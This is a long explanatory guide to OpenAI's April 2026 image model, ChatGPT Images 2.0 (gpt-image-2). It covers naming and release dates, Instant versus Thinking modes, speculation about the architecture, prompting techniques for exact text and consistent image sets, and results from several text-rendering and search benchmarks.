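# ChatGPT Images 2.0 and GPT Image 2: using and judging OpenAI's April 2026 image model

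## What OpenAI released in April 2026

ChatGPT Images 2.0 is an image generator from OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, which announced it on 21 April 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0*. A user describes a picture in words, or uploads one and describes a change to it, and the software returns a new image. An OpenAI representative told the technology site Thurrott that the company wanted image generation to be "more usable for real work, not just visual experimentation" (*OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Images 2.0*). In practice that means pictures with words and structure in them, such as slides, menus, diagrams, adverts and mock-ups of apps.

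GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, was OpenAI's newest image model for exactly twenty weeks. OpenAI published *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) on 8 September and *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) on 4 November. GPT Image 2 still matters to anyone who has to judge a picture from that summer, because people made so many. By September, OpenAI was counting more than 3 billion new images a week across ChatGPT and the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to its models.

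### Names and dates

Strictly, "ChatGPT Images 2.0" is the feature in ChatGPT, and "gpt-image-2" is the model name that developers use in API requests. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* makes the same distinction, describing the feature as running on the model. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which covers the model's risks and safeguards, refers to "the ChatGPT Images 2.0 model" and never mentions "gpt-image-2", so a search for one name will miss material that uses only the other.

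VentureBeat's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 is here and it does multilingual text* reports that OpenAI put the model on LM Arena under a third name, "duct tape", several weeks before launch. Visitors to that site compare the output of unnamed models. The Decoder also reported that some ChatGPT users, apparently in the United States, had early access. The 21 April launch is therefore not an exact cutoff for dating an image. A picture already circulating in early April could have come from GPT Image 2, though few people could have made one.

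Until March 2025, OpenAI's image models were called DALL-E and were separate from its chat models. That month, the company built image generation into GPT-4o, then one of its main chat models, as *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced. Developers got the same technology a month later as gpt-image-1, as Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Releases its Advanced Image Generation Model to the ChatGPT API* reported. OpenAI released an upgrade that December, which it announced in *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025). OpenAI's April 2026 system card numbers the GPT-4o generator 1.0 and the December upgrade 1.5, so the next version is 2.0.

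| Date | Name in ChatGPT | Name in the API |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | GPT-4o image generation | none at launch |
| April 2025 | no change | gpt-image-1 |
| 16 December 2025 | ChatGPT Images (later "1.5") | GPT Image 1.5 |
| 21 April 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.0 | gpt-image-2 |
| 8 September 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5 Flare and GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst |
| 4 November 2026 | Images 2.6 | GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst |

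From September onward, each release has two API models, so the name "GPT Image 2.5" alone does not specify which model is meant. The time between generations has also shrunk, from almost nine months between the first two to eight weeks between the last two. A review or benchmark that refers only to "ChatGPT's image generator" is useful only if it is dated.

The April release also replaced GPT Image 1.5 as the default model, though the older model stayed in the API for software that depended on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* gave 12 May 2026, three weeks after the launch, as the retirement date for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3.

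### Who got what

The release had two modes. Instant mode, the default, draws without a long reasoning step. Everyone with an account for ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, got it on the first day. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* reported that this included people on the free tier. Instant mode came with the general gains in image quality, so free users lacked only the extras.

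Those extras were in Thinking mode, in which a reasoning model plans the picture first and can search the web. OpenAI limited this mode to paying customers. Its launch-day post on X lists the Plus, Pro and Business plans and adds "Enterprise soon" (OpenAI, 2026). Plus and Pro are subscriptions for individuals, while Business and Enterprise are for organisations.

Enterprise customers did not get access at launch, but The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Launched With Native Thinking, Multiple Output Capabilities, & More* reported that they would shortly. In the thread under OpenAI's developer announcement, *Introducing gpt-image-2* (2026), someone asked about the enterprise tier and was told that access was coming to Enterprise and Edu, the plan for universities, "soon". OpenAI had staggered earlier image releases in a similar way. In March 2025 it gave the GPT-4o generator to free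 and individual users first and promised it to Enterprise and Edu later, and in December 2025 it held back the new Images section of ChatGPT from Business and Enterprise customers.

The Pro plan's benefits are less clear. VentureBeat, which attended the press briefing, reported that Pro subscribers would also get "ImageGen Pro", for more advanced generation. OpenAI did not explain in its materials whether that meant better pictures, higher limits, larger files or something else. VentureBeat's advice, which seems sensible, was that companies should treat Thinking mode as the upgrade that mattered until OpenAI clarified this.

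Developers could use gpt-image-2 through the API from the first day and paid by usage. In Codex, they could generate images inside their current project without a separate API key (the credential that ties requests to a paying account). Someone building a website, for example, could create an icon or a banner without leaving the editor.

### The headline claims

OpenAI claimed that the model can render small and dense text, and that it handles non-Latin writing much better than its predecessors, "particularly in Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi, and Bengali", as quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026). It also said the model accepts shapes from 3:1 (a wide banner) to 1:3 (a tall bookmark) and produces images of up to 2K, or roughly 2,000 pixels across, through the API, with larger sizes in beta. With Thinking mode on, the company said, one request can produce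 up to eight images that share characters and objects. (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0, Codex Labs developer training service* (2026) gives the number as ten, but PetaPixel quotes OpenAI as saying eight.) The model's built-in knowledge runs to December 2025, according to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, so anything later has to come from the user or a web search.

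According to PetaPixel, OpenAI acknowledged at the same time that the model has weaknesses in precise physical reasoning, fine structural accuracy, very dense textures and highly detailed diagrams. A person may need to check the textures and diagrams.

### How image generators work

Most image generators of the past few years use one of two methods, and articles about GPT Image 2 often mention the difference.

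The first is diffusion. In training, developers add a known amount of random noise to a real picture and have a neural network estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. They repeat this with a huge number of pictures, at every level from slight noise to pure noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise, uses the prompt to estimate which part of the canvas is noise, removes a little of it, and repeats. The whole canvas changes at every step. According to *Adventures in pixel space* (2025), blurry shapes appear first and fix the composition, and the detail comes later. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all work this way.

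The second method is autoregressive generation, and it is how chatbots write. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and predicts each from everything before it. An image model can do the same if its designers cut pictures into small patches and give each patch a numerical code. The model then predicts the first patch from the prompt, the second from the prompt and the first patch, and so on, usually from the top left corner to the bottom right. In symbols, for patches x₁ to xₙ:

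p(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | x₁, prompt) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, prompt)

The left side is the probability of the whole picture, which the right side breaks into a chain of predictions of the kind a language model makes. The first DALL-E, which came before the diffusion boom, also worked this way.

For someone who only wants a poster, Images 2.0 matters mostly because it spells better. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text* gives the example of a Mexican menu requested from DALL-E 3 two years earlier, which could come back with "enchuita" and "burrto". Asmelash Teka Hadgu, the founder of Lesan AI, told TechCrunch in 2024 that a diffusion model learns to reconstruct pictures, and because lettering takes up a tiny share of the pixels in most of them, the model learns the patterns that cover more of the area. Readers spot a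 slightly wrong letter at once, even though it adds very little to the model's training error.

The Verge reported in March 2025 that Gabriel Goh, who led OpenAI's image research, thought the autoregressive method might account for the GPT-4o generator's better text and better "binding". Binding means attaching each property to the right object, so that a request for a red cube and a blue ball does not produce a blue cube. According to the same report, OpenAI also credited "many months of small improvements" for the quality of the text. Nobody outside the company can separate the two causes, so readable lettering is weak evidence about which method a model uses.

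A system can also combine the two methods. In 2025, Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, relayed "best guesses" that GPT-4o first lays out a rough image patch by patch, then passes it to a diffusion model, which starts from that draft instead of random noise. Such a system would get its composition from the patch-by-patch step and its fine detail from diffusion.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the architecture

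OpenAI did disclose the basic architecture of the GPT-4o generator. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) states that DALL-E "operates as a diffusion model" and that 4o image generation is "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". This description doesn't rule out a final diffusion stage, as in the guess above.

The GPT Image 2 system card covers safety tests and provenance but not architecture. At the press briefing, OpenAI declined to tell reporters what kind of model it was, according to TechCrunch. Boyuan Chen, the research lead, told VentureBeat that the architecture had been "revamped from scratch" and called the result a "generalist model" and a "GPT for images". He would not confirm whether it used diffusion or autoregression.

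OpenAI has said nothing more, and its statements reveal little about whether the model is autoregressive. "GPT for images" could hint that it is, since GPT models write text that way, or could simply refer to the model's range. Chen was describing a model that can handle many kinds of visual task, including changes of viewpoint and spatial puzzles. OpenAI also bills image output in tokens, which would suit an autoregressive model, but a company can choose any billing unit. The most tempting argument is probably that the model descends from GPT-4o, though the phrase "revamped from scratch" counts against it.

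Some writers have described the model's design anyway. Trilogy AI's *How the Machines Finally Learned to Draw* presents GPT Image 2 as a hybrid in which a language-model-style network produces image tokens and "a small diffusion decoder at the end" turns them into pixels. It links this design to Transfusion, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, and cites Chen's phrase "revamped from scratch" as support. That phrase shows only that the design changed, not what it changed to. The link to Transfusion is also inaccurate, because Transfusion trains a single network both to predict text and to remove noise from image patches, with no separate diffusion decoder. The hybrid account may still be right, but it is a reasonable guess from published research, and any prediction about the model's strengths or failures that depends on it is also a guess.

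OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the next release, adds a paragraph on training data that the 2.0 card lacked. It names the sources in general terms: public material from the internet, data from partners, and information from users and from the company's own trainers and researchers. Like the 2.0 card, it does not explain how the model turns any of that data into a picture.

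## Choosing between Instant and Thinking modes

OpenAI has disclosed more about what Thinking mode does than about how the model draws, but only in a few sentences. OpenAI writes in the system card that the mode adds "reasoning and tool use" to image generation so that it can "turn a basic prompt into a well-researched and thought-through final image". It adds in its developer post that reasoning models can "research, transform inputs, generate variations, and self-check". Most of the finer detail comes from reporters who attended the briefing or tried the feature.

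### A Thinking request, step by step

Suppose a museum employee uploads a ten-page exhibition plan and asks for a poster that includes this week's opening hours.

The reasoning model first reads the prompt and the file, a step OpenAI vaguely calls "transform inputs". VentureBeat's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 is here and it does multilingual text*, paraphrasing the launch announcement, says more clearly that ChatGPT can analyse uploaded material when a thinking model is selected. For the museum, the model has to pick a title, the dates and perhaps one striking object out of ten pages, and if it picks the wrong details, the poster will be wrong before any drawing starts. If an employee already knows what belongs on the poster, it is better to include that in the prompt.

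OpenAI does document that Thinking mode can search the web. According to heise online, it brings in web information "as needed", so it may not search at all. It is safer to ask for a search and give the date for which the opening hours must be right. Neither the system card nor the developer post explains whether the search collects only text or also photographs for the model to work from. A commenter under the developer post thought that ChatGPT's search could return images, but that the API's search tool did not pass them on. Access to photographs hardly matters for opening hours, but it matters a lot for a picture of a car that went on sale last week.

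What we know about the planning step comes mostly from reporters. TechRadar's *'Not just generating images. It's thinking'* says the system breaks a request into parts and decides how they should fit together before it draws. OpenAI mentions reasoning but doesn't say what form the plan takes. Published research systems show some possibilities. *Agentic Visual Generation*, a survey by Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026), describes one system that turns a request into a list of objects, each with a rectangle marking its place on the canvas, and another that looks up definitions and reference pictures and adds them to the prompt. Thinking mode may do either, both or something else.

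GPT Image 2 then draws the picture, and the system checks it. OpenAI describes this step only as a "self-check". eWeek says the mode verifies its work before showing it to the user, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) says it can double-check its output. None of the three explains what the system checks the picture against, or whether it redraws a picture that fails.

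That second gap matters because Huang and colleagues, who sort image systems by what the controlling model can change, also consider whether the model looks at a result and then acts differently because of it. They put unclear cases in the lower category until someone demonstrates that the result affected what the model did next. By that standard, OpenAI has claimed a self-correcting system but hasn't shown one. The model's check of its own work is also separate from the safety filters, which examine the finished picture in both modes for policy violations and so wouldn't flag a poster for listing the wrong opening hours.

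### Launch demonstrations and early tests

At the press briefing, Adele Li, OpenAI's product lead for ChatGPT Images, uploaded a complex PowerPoint file about internal product strategy and asked for a poster. According to VentureBeat, the poster condensed the main data, used the correct logos and kept the style of the original slides. This is a good demonstration of the reading step because the model could get the material only from the file. But OpenAI supplied the file and chose the example, so the demonstration shows that the feature can work but is weak evidence of how often it does.

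TeamDay's *OpenAI Images 2.0* describes a harder test from the livestream. A presenter asked Thinking mode to find social media reactions to "duct tape", the model's code name during testing, and put them in an image with a working QR code for chatgpt.com. A QR code is one of the few parts of a generated picture that anyone can check in a second, by scanning it. Checking the reactions would take longer, since someone would have to find each post and compare the wording.

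Trilogy AI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Explained* describes a demonstration of Instant mode in which a presenter turned a team photo into a magazine cover with a coherent layout and paragraphs of readable text. So a design with a lot of text doesn't automatically call for Thinking mode, though this cover needed no outside facts.

Reporters' own tests were more mixed. For Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026), Ina Fried spent a day with the model. It turned photos of Fried and a 13-year-old playing sport into trading cards, taking the team logos from their uniforms, and it made a convincing old-fashioned album page from two wedding photos. A mahjong cheat sheet was accurate but lacked polish. The clearest failure was a mock newspaper meant to carry the latest Axios headlines. The first version used old articles, and the second had the latest stories but looked more like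 a mock-up than a finished newspaper. Axios did not say which mode produced each result, but the newspaper needed a web search, so it presumably used Thinking.

VentureBeat's reporter, who had access to the model for one night and a morning, asked for a map of the Aztec, Maya and Inca empires at their respective heights. The model produced a map with a legible legend and borders that the reporter called "seemingly" accurate. The reporter was right to be cautious, since checking the borders properly would take a historical atlas.

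Published waiting times are imprecise. Li told reporters that the advanced modes are slower because they do more reasoning and searching. VentureBeat wrote of "waiting an extra minute", TechCrunch of "just a few minutes" for a multi-panel comic, and Axios found that images could take "quite a while". None of them timed the two modes side by side. OpenAI reported in September that Images 2.5 had cut waiting times by up to 50% compared with 2.0, so these figures are also dated. OpenAI's help page for the newer version, *Images in ChatGPT*, still warned that an image may take a few minutes, depending on how complex the request is. Users can do other things in ChatGPT while they wait.

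### Sets of up to eight images

Thinking mode's most distinctive extra feature is that it can generate up to eight matching images, which OpenAI, quoted by PetaPixel, says "sequentially build on one another". Li said that users previously had to prompt for one image at a time and stitch the results together, which she called "cumbersome". According to The Decoder, OpenAI suggests using the feature to make pages of manga from one picture and a text prompt, a series of social media graphics, or designs for the different rooms of a house.

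Developers can also get several images from one API request by setting the parameter n to the number they want, but the API treats the prompt as a description of one picture and returns n attempts at it. If the prompt describes a girl chasing a kite and n is 8, the developer gets eight pictures of that scene, and the girl may well look different in each. OpenAI promises no continuity between them. The parameter is useful for choosing the best of several drafts. A developer who wants a story has to request the pages one by one and send an approved page as a reference image each time.

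OpenAI has not explained how Thinking mode keeps the images in a set consistent. The phrase "sequentially build on one another" suggests that the model uses page 1 as input when it draws page 2. The reasoning model could instead write one description of the characters and reuse it for every page, or the system could do both. With only a shared description, any detail it leaves out, such as the number of buttons on a coat, can change from page to page. If each page is based on the one before, a mistake on page 3 can still appear on page 8.

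Research systems use both methods. *MangaFlow* (2026), a system that turns stories into manga, stores and reuses pictures of characters and scenes, which keeps characters more consistent in its example pages. *S2ED* (2026), a system for illustrating stories, comes with a dataset that includes written descriptions of each character's hairstyle, clothing and accessories. A user can use both methods without knowing what OpenAI does internally.

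### A worked example: an eight-page picture story

A prompt for a short picture book might read:

> Make eight separate images, one for each page of a picture book, in this order. Use loose watercolour with thin brown ink outlines on cream paper for every page, and include no text. Mina is seven, with short black hair, a straight fringe, a yellow raincoat with four black buttons, red boots and a green bag on her left hip. Bruno is a small brown dog with a white left ear and a blue collar. Nobody else appears. Page 1: Mina and Bruno leave a house with a blue front door, carrying a red kite. Page 2: They fly the kite on a beach. Page 3: The string snaps. Page 4: Mina loses her right boot in the mud while running after the kite. Page 5: Mina, wearing one boot, sees the kite in a pine tree. Page 6: Bruno pulls the string. Page 7: The kite falls on them both. Page 8: They arrive back at the blue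 door, with Mina still missing a boot.

The prompt includes the word "separate" because the model can also draw grids of small pictures, and "eight pages" alone could produce one image with eight panels. The prompt describes each character once, in details that a reader can count or point to. If it only said "a cheerful girl in a raincoat", the model could draw a different coat each time. Each page has one visible event, just as each sentence in the *S2ED* dataset's stories describes something an artist could draw.

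The story prompt includes two details as tests. The boot disappears on page 4 and must stay missing, so the model has to carry a change forward as well as repeat a description. The blue door returns after six pages without it. If the characters matter more than speed, the user can first ask for a sheet showing Mina and Bruno from several angles, correct it, and upload it with the prompt.

It is easy to miss errors when reading the finished pages in order, because the story pulls the eye along. The storyboard test in *DynaVieW* (2026), a study of how scenes change over time, uses a better method. It takes all the pictures that should show one character and asks a judge whether this is the same character with the same attributes, then does the same for each location. Style gets a separate question, with every picture on view at once. A person can do this by putting the eight images side by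 side and looking at one thing at a time. In this story, drift could look like this:

| Look at | On pages | Signs of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Mina | 1–8 | Her fringe grows, a button disappears, she looks ten instead of seven |
| Bruno | 1–8 | The white ear changes sides, the collar turns red |
| The lost boot | 5–8 | It comes back, or the left boot is missing instead |
| The front door | 1 and 8 | The blue changes shade, or the house gains a step |
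| Style | 1–8 | Ink outlines thicken, or watercolour turns into glossy digital paint |
| Order | 1–8 | The kite is in the tree before its string has snapped |

The check has to use the dog's left and right, not the viewer's, because Bruno's white ear should move to the other side of the picture when he turns round.

A full set is also harder to get right than a single page. If each page independently had a 95% chance of being correct, all eight would be correct about 66% of the time. At 90% per page, that falls to about 43%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why a user should expect to repair a page or two even when the model is good. Redoing the bad page, with a good one as the reference image, usually makes more sense than rerunning the whole set and risking new errors on pages that were fine.

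### When a searched fact is wrong

Search can supply facts newer than the model's own knowledge, but they aren't always right. The museum's website may still show last month's hours, or the search may find a different museum with a similar name. Even if the reasoning model finds the right hours, the image model may print Saturday's beside Sunday. The Axios newspaper had the first kind of error, since its articles were real but out of date. OpenAI's warning about detailed diagrams covers the last kind, and eWeek singles out labels with precise arrows and references to parts.

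The best evidence on searching for new things comes from Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*. They built a benchmark called Savanna from news published in July 2026, months after GPT Image 2's training data ends. Its 500 prompts ask for things that had just appeared, such as a football club's new kit, a car or a film costume, in a new setting and without any description of what they look like. To make sure that the prompts were hard, the researchers ran an image search for each item, took eight results and calculated

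confusion = 1 − (results that show the right item ÷ all results)

They kept an item only if its confusion was at least 0.5, meaning at least half of the pictures showed something else. An AI judge then scored each generated image, mainly on whether it matched a true picture of the item and partly on whether it showed the requested scene correctly.

The researchers ran GPT Image 2 through the API with web search on, and it scored 26.4. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 26.1 and Nano Banana 2 scored 34.9. These scores are low, but the prompts were chosen for their difficulty, and a request for a familiar subject such as the Eiffel Tower would do far better. The test also did not use ChatGPT's Thinking mode itself.

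Li and colleagues also looked at why such searches fail. A new item has few photographs online, and search engines may not have indexed them yet. Searches also return similar items, such as last season's kit alongside this season's. The only correct photo may show the item on a crowded stage, in which case the image model tends to copy the other objects too. Their own search agent, Ranger-8B, reads text reports to learn what the item should look like, compares candidate photos with those facts and with each other, and crops the best one. With Ranger's reference pictures, Nano Banana Pro's score rose from 26.1 to 58.9. The image model was the same, so most of its trouble had been in finding the right picture. The researchers did not report the same experiment with GPT Image 2, but the lesson probably applies there too. For a new product or uniform, finding an official photo, cropping it to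 the item and uploading it will probably work better than leaving the search to Thinking mode.

GPT Image 2 can also get established knowledge wrong. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), a benchmark of natural-science illustrations, compares it with eight other models. GPT Image 2 had the highest average scores for following instructions (0.664) and for what the benchmark calls reasoning enrichment (0.334). On semantic precision, the measure closest to factual accuracy, it scored 0.703 and came fourth, behind Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro (0.747), Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 5.0.

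The self-check does little to catch errors that come from a bad source. If the system takes a poster's opening hours from an outdated page and then checks the poster against the same page, it will miss the error. Splitting the job into two requests works better. The user first asks ChatGPT for a list of the facts as text, with a link and a date for each, and checks them. The user then asks for the image and tells the model to use only that list. Afterwards, the user compares every number and label in the image with the list and checks that each label points to the right object.

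### Does Thinking make better pictures?

There appears to be no controlled comparison of picture quality between the two modes. The closest is a single trial by The Decoder, which asked both modes for a monkey with a pink banana sitting on a tiger, with a horse riding an astronaut behind them, all looking like a photo from a good camera. Image models tend to put the astronaut on the horse because that is the more usual arrangement. Both modes got this right, but the Instant picture looked slightly artificial, while the Thinking picture looked much more like a photograph.

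That is mildly encouraging for Thinking, but it also counts in favour of Instant, which handled the difficult part of the prompt without the extra step. The same prompt gives a different image every time, so with only one picture from each mode, the difference in realism could easily be chance.

For the system card, OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts through both modes, but it measured how often they produced forbidden images, not image quality. Savanna doesn't compare the modes' image quality either, because it tested GPT Image 2 only with search on. It is therefore unknown how much search improved the images.

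A proper test would run many prompts several times each in both modes and have people judge the results without knowing which mode produced them. Huang and colleagues argue that such a comparison should also hold the image model, tools, budget and judge fixed. Informal comparisons don't control for budget. If Thinking takes three times as long, a fair comparison is between its picture and the best of three Instant pictures.

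A good plan may not lead to a good picture. *Thinking in Pictures* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested image models on 2,000 visual problems, such as mazes and incomplete patterns, by asking them to draw the answer. The models often produced images that were "locally plausible but globally illogical", with convincing details that didn't form a solution. On the tasks that all the models could attempt, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview scored 59.7 and GPT Image 1 scored 37.6. The study didn't test GPT Image 2, which may well do better than GPT Image 1. But OpenAI lists similar weaknesses for GPT Image 2, including origami instructions, Rubik's Cube positions, and hidden or reversed surfaces. For those, users should check the result carefully in either mode.

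### When the slower mode is worth it

Instant can't search the web for a picture, work from a long document or make a matching set of images in one go, so these requests need Thinking. Users without access can partly make up for this by looking up the facts themselves, pasting them into an Instant prompt and making a series one page at a time with a reference image. Free users don't have Thinking. In April, OpenAI said organisations on the Enterprise and Edu plans would get it "soon", and it was still promising this on its help page after Images 2.5 came out in September.

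For everything else, the choice is about time. Suppose an Instant picture takes t minutes to make and c minutes to check, and a fraction p of the pictures are good enough to use. On average the user needs 1/p attempts, so a usable picture costs (t + c)/p minutes. If Thinking takes T minutes and succeeds with probability q, it is worth choosing when

(T + c)/q < (t + c)/p

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a simple birthday card takes one minute to generate in Instant and three in Thinking. A glance is enough to check either, so c is close to zero. If half the Instant cards are good, a usable one takes two minutes on average, while Thinking takes three even if it never fails. Now suppose a dense infographic takes the same time to generate but ten minutes to check. If Instant succeeds a quarter of the time and Thinking half the time, a usable infographic takes an average of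 44 minutes with Instant and 26 with Thinking.

The rule is to start with Instant when you can tell at a glance whether the picture is right, and to use Thinking when the request needs search, a long document or a set of matching images, or when checking each failed attempt would take longer than making it.

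## Getting text, layout and languages right

Text often makes a picture slow to check, because a single wrong digit ruins a phone number, while a slightly odd cloud usually doesn't matter. GPT Image 2 is far better at lettering than OpenAI's earlier image models, so its remaining mistakes are easy to miss. They tend to be in the small print or in extra words the user didn't request.

### Why image generators misspell

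*UltraText Bench* (2026), a benchmark for images that contain a lot of text, suggests several likely causes of misspellings besides lettering's small share of most training pictures. One is that many image models receive the prompt as tokens. "Croissants" may reach the model as one or two codes instead of ten letters, so the model must have learned the spelling elsewhere. Many models also draw in a compressed format and expand the result at the end, which can lose thin strokes. And the web has far fewer pictures with good transcriptions of their lettering than with ordinary captions.

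The researchers behind the benchmark did not test these explanations, and it is unclear which of them apply to GPT Image 2.

A longer text gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If each character independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, a shop sign with 57 characters would be perfect 94% of the time, a storefront with 423 characters 65% of the time, and a full page with 2,387 characters only 9% of the time. Spreading the text over many places also makes the task harder, because the model has to give each piece the right position and size and fit it to its surface while composing the rest of the scene.

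### Writing a prompt for exact text

OpenAI has rewritten its advice since GPT Image 2 came out. Its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* covers that newer model first, then 2.5, and ends with short references for older models. The paragraph on exact text is the same for 2.6 and 2.5. OpenAI sends GPT Image 2 users to the shared guide for text techniques but warns that outputs can differ across models. The method below probably works for GPT Image 2 too, but the guide's sample images don't show what GPT Image 2 would produce.

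1. Put the exact wording in quotation marks, with the capitals and punctuation you want.
2. For each piece of text, give its position, relative size and lettering style.
3. Spell unusual words and names letter by letter.
4. State how many times each piece should appear, and ask for no other text.
5. If the image has small print, dense information or several fonts, compare the medium and high quality settings.
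6. Enlarge the result and check every word against your list.

In the API, GPT Image 2 accepts low, medium, high and auto quality. The guide also covers the higher levels "xhigh" and "max" and a "complexity" setting that controls how much the model plans, but those belong to the newer models and don't appear in the GPT Image 2 reference.

A prompt for a museum poster could look like this:

> A portrait poster for a small museum, with dark blue sans-serif lettering on white. Top centre, largest: "TIDE TABLES". Directly below, at half that size: "Prints by Wyn Llewelyn". Spell the surname L-l-e-w-e-l-y-n. In the middle, a woodcut of a harbour, with no lettering on the boats or buildings. Bottom left, small: "Tue–Sat 10:00–17:00". Bottom right, small: "Free entry". Each of these four texts appears exactly once. No other words, numbers, logos or watermarks.

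The surname needs spelling out because "Llewellyn", with a second double l, is also common, and a model may use a spelling it has seen more often. The prompt mentions boats and buildings because real boats have names painted on them, and a general ban on extra text is easier to follow if the prompt also names the places where text would normally appear.

If one word comes out wrong, sending the picture back and asking for that single correction is usually better than starting again. OpenAI recommends changing one thing at a time and repeating what must stay the same. For text that has to be perfect, such as a dosage or a legal notice, it is still better to leave a blank panel in the picture and type the words in with design software.

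Asking a chatbot to proofread the image is useful but not enough. Models that read images can read a misspelled word as the correct one, because the correct spelling is more likely in context. People do this too, so it helps to check prices, dates and names first, since the surrounding sentence doesn't show what they should be.

### UltraText Bench and the bakery

UltraText uses 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, which the researchers drafted with an AI model and revised by hand. The prompts cover 24 kinds of scene, including street signs, newspapers, receipts, dashboards and comics. Each gives the exact wording for four to twelve separate pieces of text, or "regions". The three difficulty levels are Hard, Very Hard and Extreme. The higher levels have both more characters and more regions, so readers can't use the results to separate the effect of text length from that of the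 number of regions.

One of the Hard prompts describes a bakery on a cobbled street, with four regions and 423 characters. The last column below gives invented examples of errors that a quick look could miss.

| Region | Position | Characters | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop name on a wooden sign | Top centre | 57 | "Since 1987" becomes "Since 1937" |
| Tagline on an oak plank | Top centre, under the name | 103 | "Sourdough" loses a letter |
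| Menu on a chalkboard | Middle left | 160 | The croissants have the focaccia's price |
| Opening hours on a brass plate | Bottom right | 103 | The shop closes at 3:00 instead of 2:00 |

The shop sign, "DAILY BREAD" in large cream letters, has only 13% of the characters, but it is the first thing anyone sees, and if it is right, the whole picture looks right. Customers would care more about the prices and opening hours, which are in smaller lettering.

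To score the images, the researchers used Q-Judger, a model that takes in both pictures and text. It receives the image and the full list of regions, and returns six ratings from 0 to 100. The researchers combine them like this:

composite = 0.60 × (accuracy + completeness) / 2 + 0.30 × readability + 0.05 × (position + layout) / 2 + 0.05 × fit with the scene

Q-Judger gave one of GPT Image 2's bakery pictures 85 for accuracy, 95 for completeness, 95 for readability, 90 for position, 95 for layout and 98 for fit, with a composite of 92.0. It doesn't score individual regions, so the missing points could come from an error in a comma or in the price of a loaf. The composite formula would still give 70 to a picture with zero accuracy and full marks for everything else. Another GPT Image 2 picture, of a shampoo bottle, scored 91.6 even though the product's title was missing.

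The researchers generated four images per prompt and ran GPT Image 2 at Low, its lowest quality setting. It ranked first among 24 model configurations, with an overall composite score of 99.35.

| Language and level | Mean characters | Mean regions | GPT Image 2 (Low) | Nano Banana 2 | GPT Image 1.5 (High) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Hard | 490 | 4.7 | 99.73 | 98.82 | 97.28 |
| English, Very Hard | 1,023 | 7.1 | 99.58 | 97.32 | 92.32 |
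| English, Extreme | 2,387 | 9.4 | 99.36 | 96.82 | 77.21 |
| Chinese, Hard | 395 | 4.9 | 99.32 | 96.46 | 39.18 |
| Chinese, Very Hard | 627 | 6.2 | 99.48 | 95.48 | 23.54 |
| Chinese, Extreme | 744 | 8.4 | 98.61 | 97.12 | 18.22 |

GPT Image 2's score barely drops as the load grows, while its predecessor loses 20 points in English, even at a higher quality setting. Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The two- or three-point gap between GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 is less certain because the researchers published no confidence intervals.

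The scores are also Q-Judger's ratings, not percentages of correct characters. Q-Judger gave 83.6% of GPT Image 2's images full marks on all six ratings. At least one of those images, which shows 5,230 characters of computer code, has deformed characters in the bottom right corner. Q-Judger also scored an image of a Chinese group chat too low, giving it zero for accuracy and completeness although related text was plainly visible. Ten people helped check the automatic scores, but *UltraText Bench* doesn't report how often they agreed with Q-Judger or with each other.

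The code picture also shows why a good prompt isn't enough for small print. The image is 1024 by 1024 pixels, so even if the text filled all of it, each character would get only about 200 pixels, a square about 14 pixels wide. A larger image or less text would help. A higher quality setting might too, but this benchmark can't show how much, because GPT Image 2 already scores near the top of the scale at the Low setting.

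The prompts also use placeholders for contact details, such as "TELCODE-A0001" for a phone number, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence on whether GPT Image 2 gets real ones right.

### Text that nobody requested

*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite. On its text test, GPT Image 2 scored 0.56 out of 1 for character accuracy, well behind ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 at 0.79. The test has 2,000 prompts, again split between English and Chinese, with only about 22 characters of text to render in each, which should be easier than a newspaper page.

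The explanation is mostly in the two numbers behind that score:

precision = correct characters / all characters in the image

recall = correct characters / all characters requested

GPT Image 2 had a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.52. At those rates, an image that should contain 100 characters would have 85 of them correct, but it would contain about 163 characters in total, so about 78 would be wrong or unrequested. Misspellings can account for at most 15 of those 78, because only 15 requested characters failed to appear correctly. The other 63 or more must be additions. The rates are averages over many images, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that extra text is a bigger problem than spelling.

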